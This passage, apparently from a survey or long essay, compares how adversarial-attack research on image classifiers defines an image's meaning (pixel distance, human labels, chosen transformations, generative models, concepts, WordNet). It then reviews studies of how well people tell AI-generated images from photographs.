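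The theorems treat an image as a long sequence of independent symbols with the same distribution. Real images don't fit this description, but Hamdi and Gündüz defend it as an idealisation that makes exact results possible. The requirement is also looser than it may sound, because each critic's average score only has to stay below some ceiling, which can differ from critic to critic and may be high for some of them. Hamdi and colleagues also show a technical problem with Theis's formula. The likelihood ratio behind $U$ needs an additional scaling factor to be strictly universal for sequences of every possible length, although this may not matter when all images have the same fixed size.

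## Definitions of an image's meaning in attack research

The universal critic measures only realism, so it could not detect whether an attacker had swapped the lizard for a snake. Semantic preservation needs a separate definition, and researchers have used at least six. These definitions give different results for particular pictures, and each depends on an assumption that is not stated in its formula.

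$\mathcal{O}(x)$ denotes the true label of an image $x$, or a special "no label" value if the image shows nothing recognisable. An adversarial example $x^*$ for a classifier $f$ satisfies $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* starts from this definition and explains that it has proved hard to work with because no program can compute $\mathcal{O}$. Researchers therefore replace $\mathcal{O}$ with something they can compute or at least ask people about.

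### Small pixel distance

The oldest replacement leaves $\mathcal{O}$ out altogether. If the classifier labelled the original $x$ correctly, then $x^*$ counts as an adversarial example when

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The unstated assumption is that $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ for every picture within distance $\varepsilon$. Bartoldson and colleagues found small photographs for which this fails. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* reports a more direct test, in which the researchers tried to change the label people give a picture while staying within the bound.

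Researchers took 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. For each digit, a program found the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the original. One "3" became a "5" after changes to 20 of its 784 pixels. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of untouched digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the raters agreed on the same new one. When the program tried to alter as few pixels as possible, the label changed for 55 of the 100 digits, with about 26 pixels altered on average. The raters labelled carefully, agreeing unanimously on 98 of the 100 untouched digits.

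The researchers repeated the test with a limit on how much any single pixel could change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 let the program change people's labels for 21% of the digits, and a limit of 0.4 for 37%. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand under the 0.4 limit, the figure rose to 88%. These numbers don't carry over to ImageNet, because 0.4 is nearly thirteen times the usual limit of 8/255 for colour photographs. But researchers defending digit classifiers had chosen the 0.4 limit themselves. One team had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within that limit could alter their classifier's answer. The proof was correct, but the classifier's labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, because it kept giving the original label, as guaranteed, when the edits had changed the label people gave.

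*Fundamental Tradeoffs* calls a distance aligned with $\mathcal{O}$ if every picture that $\mathcal{O}$ labels the same as $x$ is closer to $x$ than every picture it labels differently. Pixel norms fail this test. In one photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple gave an $L_2$ distance of 19 from the original, the same distance as adding invisible random noise.

They also proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, and so would already have a classifier without adversarial examples. Judging an attack does not require full alignment, which covers every pair of pictures, however different. It only requires a distance that works for the changes the attack can make.

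### The same answer from a person

Hosseini and Poovendran put the human observer into the formula. Their attacker has to

$$\text{find } x^* \text{ such that } \Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \text{ and } F(x^*) \neq F(x),$$

where $F$ is the classifier and $\Omega$ is "the human vision system". This is close to what most people mean by semantic preservation, but the formula does not specify what $\Omega$ returns. It can't be everything a person sees, because anyone can see that a green frog has turned purple. It has to be something like the name of the main object, so the definition assumes a question that the viewer is answering. It also assumes that the answer doesn't depend on who is looking or for how long.

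Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed that viewing time matters. They changed the pixel values of photographs by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale so that ten neural networks would make errors such as taking a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and chose between the two answers. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down, so a general loss of quality can't explain the whole effect. The difference from the upside-down version was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

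People with unlimited viewing time were generally not fooled, so for the same altered picture, $\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x)$ can be false after a glance but true after a longer look.

Fazlija and colleagues replace the single observer with a group. To state the definition in *SCOOTER*, let $h(x)$ be the label that human annotators most often give picture $x$, and let $R_H(x)$ be a person's rating of how modified the picture looks. The definition assumes that the original $x$ has exactly one correct label $c$ and that the model under attack gets it right, so $f(x) = c$. The attacker applies some transformation that no pixel norm limits and obtains $x'$. This is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

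1. Semantic preservation: $h(x') = h(x)$. The most common human label stays the same.
2. Attack success: $f(x') \neq h(x')$. The model disagrees with that label.
3. $\Delta$-imperceptibility: $\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \leq \Delta$, where $x$ is now a random picture from the source. On average, people rate the altered picture as about as modified as ordinary pictures of its kind.

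The paper's own study uses a tolerance $\Delta$ of 0.2. Because the definition takes an absolute value, a picture also fails if people find it much *less* modified than the average photograph, even though this would not be a problem for an attacker.

The assumption of a single correct label prevents two kinds of cheating. Without it, an attacker could claim success on an unaltered picture that the model already got wrong, or change the model's answer for a photograph of a cat on a keyboard from "cat" to "keyboard", which is also correct. The assumption excludes such pictures but does not help decide what they mean, and ordinary photographs often show several things.

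The definition also does not state that $c$ is the label most annotators give, although this is plainly the intention. Suppose most annotators mistake a Chesapeake Bay retriever for another breed and the model labels it correctly. The unaltered photograph then meets the first two conditions, and very likely the third, so the model would count as fooled even though its label is correct. This could easily happen with ImageNet. Elsayed and colleagues named this breed as one that typical people may not be able to identify, and they merged ImageNet's narrow classes into six familiar ones for their experiment.

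The definition also ignores how many people choose the most common label. If 95 of 100 people call the original a lizard and only 40 do after the attack, with the other 60 scattered over a dozen answers, the definition still counts the meaning as preserved. Under the 70% rule in *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, the attacked image would have no consensus label.

### Mistakes that people make too

Elsayed and colleagues object to making human judgement the standard. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a *mistake*, which need not be the same as a disagreement with people. For example, a person in a hurry may well say that 91 is prime, but it is 7 times 13, so a model that says it is not prime has made no mistake. If the human answer were correct by definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans, and the paper's own experiment would make no sense. They leave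 imperceptibility out of the definition for a similar reason, since a person who changes their answer must have perceived something different.

This argument seems right, but it works much better for numbers than for pictures, because arithmetic can settle whether 91 is prime and we have no comparable way to settle what a picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues concede that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to say what its true class is. In practice, they use the label that people gave the clean picture and assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class. Their working definition is therefore pixel distance again, supported by the observation that people who aren't rushed still give the original label.

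Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog and, after the attack, looks like a dog even to someone who studies it. Neither the original photograph's label nor a longer look can settle whether the attack fooled the viewer or turned the image into a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues did not use the image in their experiment, and they say that anyone who wants to fool people who have time to look will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

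What was in front of the camera is a poor way to define an image's meaning, because it stays the same however the pixels are later changed. By that definition, if someone photographed a cat and then painted the photograph completely black, it would still show a cat, and every classifier would be wrong about it.

### Transformations chosen by the researcher

An attack program may try thousands of versions of a picture, and nobody can ask a group of people about each one. Many researchers therefore choose a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations in advance and accept anything that these produce:

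$$x^* = t(x) \text{ for some } t \in \mathcal{T}.$$

The assumption is that $\mathcal{O}(t(x)) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ for every $t$ in the set and every picture $x$. Hosseini and Poovendran make this replacement explicitly. They first state their problem in terms of $\Omega$, then drop $\Omega$ and require only $x^*_V = x_V$, where $V$ is the brightness of each pixel. They use shape bias to justify this step.

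A picture of a traffic light is a counterexample. Brightness here means the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, so pure red and pure green are equally bright. Shifting the hue by a third of the colour wheel turns a red light green and satisfies the formula exactly. People would call the object a traffic light in both pictures, but the pictures mean different things to a driver. Colour defines none of the ten classes on which Hosseini and Poovendran tested their attack, which include frogs, ships and trucks, so the assumption was fairly safe there. It is less safe for classes that are partly defined by colour, such as ImageNet's "green lizard".

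In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) openly base such a set on judgement, filling it with transformations that "we subjectively believe" to keep the meaning. For handwritten digits, they suggest scaling, rotation and a smooth warp, as if someone had stretched the paper. A small rotation is harmless, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9, and there is no natural cut-off between the two. If a rotation by one degree always preserved the meaning, then 180 of them in a row would too. The researcher has to pick a largest angle, which is the same kind of judgement as picking $\varepsilon$.

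Such judgements are hard to avoid entirely. Even the *Fundamental Tradeoffs* test, which exposed the weakness of pixel distance, relied on small shifts and rotations that the researchers took to be harmless. In this case, however, they then showed the finished digits to people.

### High probability under a model of the original

The more original contribution of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik is to describe an attack as a product of two probability distributions. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to return a particular wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$ for a version of the original $x_{\text{ori}}$. A common approach is to look for the picture $x$ with the smallest total penalty

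$$c_1\, D(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + c_2\, \ell(x, y_{\text{tar}}),$$

where $D$ is a distance, $\ell$ is a loss that gets smaller as the classifier moves towards the wanted label, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance. Each penalty can be turned into a distribution:

$$p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}) \propto e^{-c_1 D(x_{\text{ori}}, x)}, \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}}) \propto e^{-c_2 \ell(x, y_{\text{tar}})}.$$

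The sign $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant", here the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The "distance distribution" $p_{\text{dis}}$ favours pictures close to the original, and the "victim distribution" $p_{\text{vic}}$ favours pictures that the attacked classifier gets wrong in the desired way. Their product is the distribution of adversarial examples:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}).$$

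Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so $p_{\text{adv}}$ is proportional to $e^{-(c_1 D + c_2 \ell)}$. The pictures with the smallest total penalty are exactly those with the highest density under $p_{\text{adv}}$, so the attack is so far unchanged. But $p_{\text{dis}}$ describes how plausible each picture is as another version of the original, which $D$ did not obviously do.

For the squared $L_2$ distance, $D = \|x - x_{\text{ori}}\|_2^2$ and therefore

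$$p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}) \propto e^{-c_1 \|x - x_{\text{ori}}\|_2^2}.$$

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every pixel has a density proportional to $e^{-\|x-\mu\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. The two expressions match if $\mu = x_{\text{ori}}$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/(2c_1)$. The penalty is thus a Gaussian centred on the original picture, except that it is cut off at the ends of the pixel scale. A heavier penalty makes the bell narrower. One can also write a strict norm bound as a distribution that is flat within the distance $\varepsilon$ of the original picture and zero outside it.

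A norm bound is therefore a claim about meaning. Under the Gaussian, the other versions of a lizard photograph are that photograph with independent noise in every pixel. Moving one pixel by half of the brightness scale gives a squared distance of 0.25, and so does moving 25 pixels by a tenth each, so the two changes count as equally faithful wherever the pixels are. The pineapple and the invisible speckle have the same $L_2$ norm, so they also count as equally good versions of the goldfinch, though few people would agree if asked.

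Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace the Gaussian with a generative model fitted to the original picture. The model may be trained on transformed copies of the picture, in which case it depends on the researcher's choice of $\mathcal{T}$. Or it may be a diffusion model pretrained on many other pictures and fine-tuned on this one. Under their definition, the higher $p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$ is, the better a changed picture keeps the original's meaning. Because the definition gives only degrees, counting successes still requires choosing a threshold.

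The definition implicitly assumes that the model's probabilities follow meaning. Serrà and colleagues' findings about simple images give reason to doubt this. If a fitted model also assigns higher probability to simpler images, it could score a blurred lizard above a sharp one in a new pose. Further training on a single picture may reduce the problem, but the definition does not rule it out.

The product also has a weakness, because a high $p_{\text{vic}}$ can make up for a low $p_{\text{dis}}$. In an invented example, a faithful picture of a lizard has $p_{\text{dis}} = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{vic}} = 0.001$, while a picture that has largely turned into a snake has $p_{\text{dis}} = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{vic}} = 0.5$. Their products are 0.0009 and 0.005, so $p_{\text{adv}}$ is more than five times as high for the snake.

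When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik used plain pixel distance to push 36 handwritten digits towards the label "1", the resulting images showed traces of both the original digit and a 1. They explain that a classifier hardened against attacks has learned what digits look like, so $p_{\text{vic}}$ is concentrated on images that resemble the target class. An image that fools a better classifier is therefore more likely to have changed in meaning.

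They introduced the fitted model to reduce this overlap. Two years later, in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) wrote that an attack on a single image still tends to produce pictures that either lose the original's meaning or fail to fool the classifier. They had a reason to stress this problem because they were proposing an alternative, but Zhang was also the first author of the earlier paper, so he was criticising his own method.

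### Membership of a concept

The alternative is to start from a set of pictures $\mathcal{C} = \{x_1, \dots, x_K\}$ of the same thing and fit the generative model to all of them:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}, y_{\text{tar}}) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}).$$

With $K = 1$ this is the previous definition. With more pictures, the attacker may produce an image with a new pose, viewpoint or background, as long as the image is a likely member of the concept.

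Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues call a concept "inherently abstract and subjective". Their examples include a rubber duck, one particular corgi puppy with a lighter left cheek, and corgis in general. The definition assumes that the pictures make clear which concept the attacker means, but several photographs of the puppy also fit all the broader readings, such as corgis in general. If the attack produces a corgi with a dark cheek, the image shows the right breed but not the same puppy. The photographs don't settle whether the breed or the individual dog matters, so the outcome depends on how the model happens to generalise.

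The pictures may also share a feature that nobody meant to include. When Elsayed and colleagues collected photographs of cats and dogs, they had to exclude those with large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs. A model fitted to a set that included them could treat the lawn as part of what a dog is. To get enough variety, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues added pictures that Stable Diffusion XL generated from descriptions by GPT-4o, so what counted as the same dog depended partly on these two programs.

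Nor does the definition limit how wide a concept may be, although the attacker gains from width. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues prove this for distributions of the form $p_{\text{dis}}(x) \propto e^{-\beta D(x, \mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the concept and a smaller $\beta$ spreads it out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p_{\text{vic}}$ and $p_{\text{dis}}$ changes with $\beta$ at the rate

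$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{vic}}}[D(x, \mu)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[D(x, \mu)].$$

The rate is positive as long as pictures that fool the classifier lie farther from the centre, on average, than the concept's own members do, and lowering $\beta$ then brings the two distributions closer together. They present this as the reason their attack succeeds more often and gives better pictures. However, the rate reaches zero only when the concept's members lie as far from the centre, on average, as the pictures that fool the classifier, and a "corgi" concept that wide would hardly be about corgis. The theorem measures how easy the attack becomes, but the person who chose the pictures has to judge whether the wider set still stands for the same thing.

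### Agreement with a text or a taxonomy

A person can also state the meaning in words. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, define the task as

$$\text{find } x_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{S}(\text{Text}) \text{ such that } \mathcal{M}(x_{\text{adv}}) \in A_{\text{Text}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}(\text{Text})$ is the set of all pictures that fit the description, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model under attack, and $A_{\text{Text}}$ is the set of answers that count as wrong. The definition doesn't require an original picture, so it covers images generated from scratch, which Fazlija and colleagues exclude. But $\mathcal{S}$ is unknown. Hu and colleagues describe it as reflecting "social consensus" or the physical world, so it is much the same as $\mathcal{O}$.

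They are more specific about $A_{\text{Text}}$. If the text asks for a great white shark and the classifier answers "tiger shark", they consider it unreasonable to call this a successful attack. They therefore look up the classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For each class they choose a broader word above it, such as "boat" for "canoe", and an answer is wrong only if that word does not stand above it as well:

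$$A_{\text{Text}} = \{\text{label} : \text{broader word} \notin \text{Ancestors}(\text{label})\}.$$

If the broader word is "boat", an attack that makes a classifier label a canoe as a "speedboat" does not count as a success. This is a clear improvement on counting every changed label, and it would also exclude confusion between dog breeds.

The method relies on the tree of words placing important differences near the top. The tree was not designed with attackers in mind, and the right level depends on how the answer will be used. Hu and colleagues removed by hand the words they considered too general, then used fixed rules to pick a level from the rest. In another experiment in the same paper, a model must classify a picture as a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. If "car" were the broader word, mistaking an ambulance for a taxi would not count as an error, even though the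 difference matters to anyone who has to let the ambulance through.

The taxonomy also leaves open whether the picture fits the text. Hu and colleagues avoid judging this with another neural network such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, because the test would then be reliable only for pictures on which CLIP cannot be fooled. Instead, they require the attacking program to produce a second, harmless picture alongside each adversarial one. If a classifier labels the harmless picture correctly and the two are similar by a measure such as LPIPS, they take this as evidence that the adversarial picture also fits the text. The norm bound rests on the same reasoning, but this check uses a better distance measure and compares the adversarial picture with a generated one instead of the original. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the check also requires that the attacking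 program is not designed to exploit it.

### Whether meaning needs a viewer and a purpose

Researchers who build image search engines faced this difficulty well before attack researchers did. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise what they called the semantic gap. This is the mismatch between what a program can extract from a picture and what the picture means to "a user in a given situation". Meaning therefore depends on both the user and the situation. They mention medieval art, in which colours have symbolic meanings. A colour shift could therefore change what a painting is about even if every object remained recognisable.

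Twenty years later, Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, illustrated the problem with a painting by Georg Achen of a woman at a castle window. Correct descriptions include a maid, a person looking out of a window, daydreaming, a sunlit room, a melancholic mood, or simply a painting. Different observers will pick different ones, and the picture alone doesn't show which one a user has in mind.

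Barz and Denzler distinguish three searches that can start from the same picture. A user may want copies of that photograph, perhaps cropped or with adjusted colours. Others may want different photographs of the same building or person, or anything of the same category. Definitions of meaning in attack research differ along similar lines. Pixel distance and fixed transformations suit the search for copies, for which, as Barz and Denzler note, a list of permitted changes is enough. A concept built from photographs of one corgi suits the search for the same individual, and a word from WordNet suits the search for a category. A new photograph of that corgi on a beach would show the same individual and category without being a copy. Researchers' claim that an attack "preserves semantics" is therefore incomplete unless they specify which kind of sameness they mean.

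Some writers go further and deny that pictures or documents have a meaning of their own. In *Image Retrieval*, Santini describes the traditional hope of computer vision that a program could, in principle, extract the meaning from the image data. In a later paper, *Ontology* (2008), he calls it misguided to think that meaning is a property of a document that can be stored separately from the activity of interpreting it. He is criticizing the use of formal hierarchies of concepts to fix what documents mean, but his argument seems to apply to WordNet as well. Enser and Sandom take a more practical approach in *Towards a comprehensive survey of the semantic gap in visual image retrieval*, sorting both images and users into types and considering what meaning each type of user finds in each type of image.

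The strong version of this view goes too far for attack research. People agree about some pictures so completely that it hardly matters who is looking, as the raters did on 98 of the 100 untouched digits. Smeulders and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad domains. In a narrow domain, such as frontal photographs of faces against a plain background, pictures vary in limited and predictable ways, and their description is well defined and more or less unique. In a broad domain, such as all the pictures on the internet, one picture has many meanings and any description is partial. Handwritten digits are about as narrow as a domain can be, while ImageNet is much closer to the broad end. A definition that works on digits may therefore work only because the domain is so narrow.

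But even the unanimous raters were answering a specific question, which was what digit they saw. To judge whether the same person had written two of the digits, they would have needed a different standard of sameness. The formulas for pixel distance, chosen transformations and fitted models don't explicitly include a viewer or a question, but they still depend on both, because someone has to set $\varepsilon$, decide that rotation is harmless or select the training pictures.

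It therefore seems better to state who is viewing the image and for what purpose, and for a real attack both are often easy to identify. In Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match, the viewers only want to follow the fight, so a strong shift in hue would do little harm, but the same shift in a picture of a traffic light could lead a driver to go instead of stop.

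## How well people tell generated images from photographs

Researchers can also test whether an image looks real by asking people. In an early test in 1986, Gary Meyer and colleagues at Cornell University built a small box with painted walls, measured the light inside it, and had a program draw the box from those measurements. According to Eriksson's *On the Measurement of Realism in Synthetic Images*, people then looked at two camera screens, one showing the drawing and the other the real box, with a curtain hiding which was which. Eriksson reports that 45% of the participants "did no better than they would have by guessing". This could mean that 45% of the people performed at chance, or that the group was right 45% of the time. Meyer's team took the result as strong support for their program, although the test covered only one very plain scene.

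Fan, Ng and colleagues, in *Image Visual Realism*, used 2,520 images they had collected in pairs, each with a photograph and a computer graphic of a similar scene. They asked 1,292 people to label images as "photo" or "CG", with about 31 people judging each one. An image's realism score was the share who called it a photo. Photographs averaged 0.83 and graphics 0.45, so people mistook photographs for graphics about one time in six.

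A separate group rated the same images on a five-point scale from "computer generated" to "photograph" and answered dozens of other questions about them. These ratings correlated at 0.78 with the first group's realism scores. Fan and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the answers to many questions. They found five, which they named visual realism, naturalness, attraction, oddness and face. Images with natural-looking light and colour scored higher on realism, while the number of objects made no difference. Images that looked like an expert photographer's work generally seemed more real, but among the most realistic images they seemed less so. The team had left out cartoons and scenes such as spaceships over a city, so these factors describe images that were already fairly plausible.

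### Ways of asking

Most experiments show one image and ask whether it is real. The answers depend both on how well a person can tell the images apart and on how readily they say "fake", so researchers need the error rates for real and generated images separately. Fan and colleagues combined the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

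The hit rate is the share of photographs that a person calls photographs, and the false-alarm rate is the share of graphics that they call photographs. $Z$ turns each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses gets a $d'$ of 0, no matter how often they say "photo". The average participant scored 1.20, equivalent to about 73% correct for someone who favors neither answer.

Graded ratings capture finer differences between images, but they have no right answer. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) avoided them for this reason in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They argue that answers to a question such as "Is the image photorealistic?" are opinions and do not show whether people can tell a generated image from a photograph.

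In a paired choice, people see a real and a generated image together and pick the real one, so a general tendency to say "fake" cannot affect the result. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested people on portraits shown singly and in pairs, and found higher accuracy with pairs. Some of this gain is automatic, because people have evidence from two images in each trial. In the bell-curve model behind $d'$, 75% accuracy on single images corresponds to about 83% on pairs. With GPT-5 portraits, one group scored 75.1% on single images and 80.8% on pairs, so having a real photograph for comparison did not seem to help beyond the automatic gain.

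Researchers can also limit the viewing time, which shows how much people notice at a glance. In 2019, Sharon Zhou and colleagues published HYPE, a fixed protocol with two versions. One version shows images for a fraction of a second, shortening the time after correct answers and lengthening it after mistakes, to find how long people need to tell real images from generated ones. The other sets no time limit and reports the percentage of wrong answers. A score of 50% means people do no better than guessing, and a higher score means they are wrong more often than right.

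### Recent results

Most later experiments have used their own designs. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a week of answers to an online quiz run by Microsoft. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, aimed to test people on difficult cases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested only faces, as Guo and colleagues did. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kind of photograph people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars or spoiled food.

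The table gives the results for single images. Brackets contain 95% intervals where the researchers reported them.

| Experiment | Generators | People | Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Amazon Titan, older face generators | about 12,500 | over 1,000 | 62% |
| Kamali and colleagues, main phase | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | 37,568 | 599 | 76% of generated images (74–77), 74% of photographs (72–76) |
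| Pavão | Midjourney | 165 | 120 | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 210 | 85% |
| Tan and colleagues | Six, including Gemini-3-Pro-Image and GPT-Image-1.5 | 136 | 1,400 | 65% of generated images (63–68), 64% of photographs (62–67) |
| Guo and colleagues, before training | StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5, GPT-5 | 524 | 60 per generator | from 57% (StyleGAN2) to 89% (Stable Diffusion 3.5) |

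The 62% average in Microsoft's quiz is hard to interpret because about two-thirds of the images that players saw were generated. A player who answered "AI" every time would have been right about two-thirds of the time and beaten the average, which Roca and colleagues describe as slightly better than a coin flip. Players recognised 63% of the generated images and, by subtraction, about 59% of the photographs, which would give roughly 61% on an even mix.

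Much of the gap between 54% and 85% probably comes from how the researchers chose their images. Pavão picked difficult ones. Kim and Kim had each generator describe a real portrait and then make a new portrait from its own description. Kamali and colleagues selected 450 of more than 3,000 generated images because they did not look artificial at first glance. They also excluded from the average every image that more than 90% of people had judged correctly.

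To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images and generated 482 new ones from the same prompts, without choosing among them. The chosen images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. For chosen images that only 30% to 50% of people had recognised, the average difference was 31 percentage points. Part of that difference is expected, because the team grouped those images by how badly people had done on them. Even so, results from the same generator and prompt can vary greatly depending on who selects the output.

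Newer generators don't always produce more convincing images. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, people found portraits from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, the hardest to recognise as generated. They were right 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, 78% with GPT-5 and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The standard deviations imply margins of error of 3 to 4 points either way, but these only account for the choice of participants. The study used just 30 portraits from each generator, and a different 30 might have changed the order.

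The choice of photographs may also explain the ranking. Guo and colleagues took theirs from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits compiled to train the first StyleGAN. StyleGAN's portraits therefore resemble ordinary Flickr photographs, whereas GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion tend to produce polished, studio-style portraits. Roca and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that players recognised faces from older generators as generated less than half the time.

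Images from some recent generators can be very hard to recognise as generated when they imitate flawed photographs. Tan and colleagues chose real photographs with poor light, blur or bad framing, and wrote these flaws into the prompts for the generated versions. People recognised only 48.5% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max as generated, but 93.0% of those from Qwen-Image-Plus.

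### Subject, viewing time and viewer

PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports success rates of 65% for faces and 59% for landscapes in the Microsoft quiz. Kamali and colleagues expected crowded scenes to be easier to judge than portraits because they give a generator more chances to make a mistake. The results only partly supported this. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72.7% for portraits to 77.2% for full-length pictures of one person, but was 76.2% for posed groups and 73.4% for unposed groups.

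People are more suspicious of images of some subjects, whether the images are real or generated. Participants in the legal-evidence study judged 51.3% of real receipts to be generated, but mistook only 29.1% of generated receipts for real ones. With damaged electronics, they judged 31.2% of real photographs to be generated and mistook 43.1% of generated images for real ones. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference, which matters because rejecting a genuine receipt and accepting a fake photograph of a broken phone harm different people.

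In an experiment by Kamali and colleagues that set viewing times at random, people recognised more generated images when they had longer to look. They recognised 72% after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty, but their accuracy on photographs stopped improving at about five seconds. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, slower answers were less accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median time of 12 seconds, were 72.0% correct, while the slowest fifth, with a median of 123 seconds, were 60.6% correct. However, these participants chose how long to look and presumably spent longer on images they found difficult, so their results do not show the effect of viewing time itself.

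Accuracy also varies with the viewer's age. Kim and Kim found that it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.2 among those using computers. A forty-year age gap would therefore mean a difference of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. These exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the participants were volunteers who came mainly through online communities and social media, and few older people used computers.

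### The cues people use

Kamali and colleagues sort the visible faults of generated images into five kinds:

- Anatomy, such as extra fingers, an overlong neck or merged bodies.
- Style, such as waxy skin or a scene lit like a film.
- Function, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that turns into a jacket, or garbled text.
- Physics, such as shadows that point in different directions.
- Social and cultural details, such as swimwear at a funeral.

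Participants left 34,675 comments explaining why they thought an image was generated. GPT-3.5, a language model, sorted the comments and found that 61% mentioned anatomy, 30% style, 21% function, 15% physics and 4% social details. The researchers themselves examined 218 of the harder images and found functional faults in 58.7% and anatomical faults in 51.4%. People may therefore overlook objects because they are busy checking hands and faces, but the comments also covered easier images, in which a deformed hand may have been the obvious thing to mention. The viewing-time experiment is better evidence that functional faults need a closer look. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy rose by 18 points on images with functional faults, compared with 11 points on images with anatomical or stylistic faults.

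Kim and Kim asked participants to tick the cues they used. Among phone users of the same age and sex who ticked the same other cues, those who ticked texture scored 4.0 points higher, and those who ticked a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. In the smaller group using computers, no cue was reliably linked to accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to reanalyse the same data, reports that a fault in the form ticked nearly every cue for 12.1% of participants. This makes the figures for individual cues less certain.

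Which cues work also depends on the generator. Guo and colleagues inspected 100 portraits from each of their five generators and found mismatched earrings and glasses in many of the StyleGAN images that included them. They recorded no faults in teeth, eyes, ears or glasses in the GPT-5 portraits, but more than half looked too perfect. This style is probably easier to avoid than an extra finger, since a user can ask for an amateur snapshot. Roca and colleagues show images from the generator Flux that look like amateur snapshots.

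### Whether training helps

Guo and colleagues used their list of faults to train two groups in different ways. One group watched a five-minute video about faults in all five generators and answered ten practice questions with explanations. The other group watched a video of one to three minutes about the single generator they would be tested on, then answered five practice questions.

The shorter, more specific training generally worked better. On single GPT-5 portraits, it raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%, while the general training barely changed accuracy (75.1% before, 75.7% after). With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general training reduced accuracy on single images from 88.0% to 81.2%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the general cues did not suit this generator's images. Most untrained people had already recognised its polished look, so advice about other faults may have distracted them.

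The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But Tan and colleagues saw no clear change in untrained participants between the first five answers (63.2% correct) and the last five (64.2%), which suggests that practice alone does little. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants five months later and found no significant decline, though part of the retest reused images from the earlier test.

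The advantage of specific training is also its limitation, because a viewer outside an experiment seldom knows which generator to suspect.

### What chance-level accuracy shows

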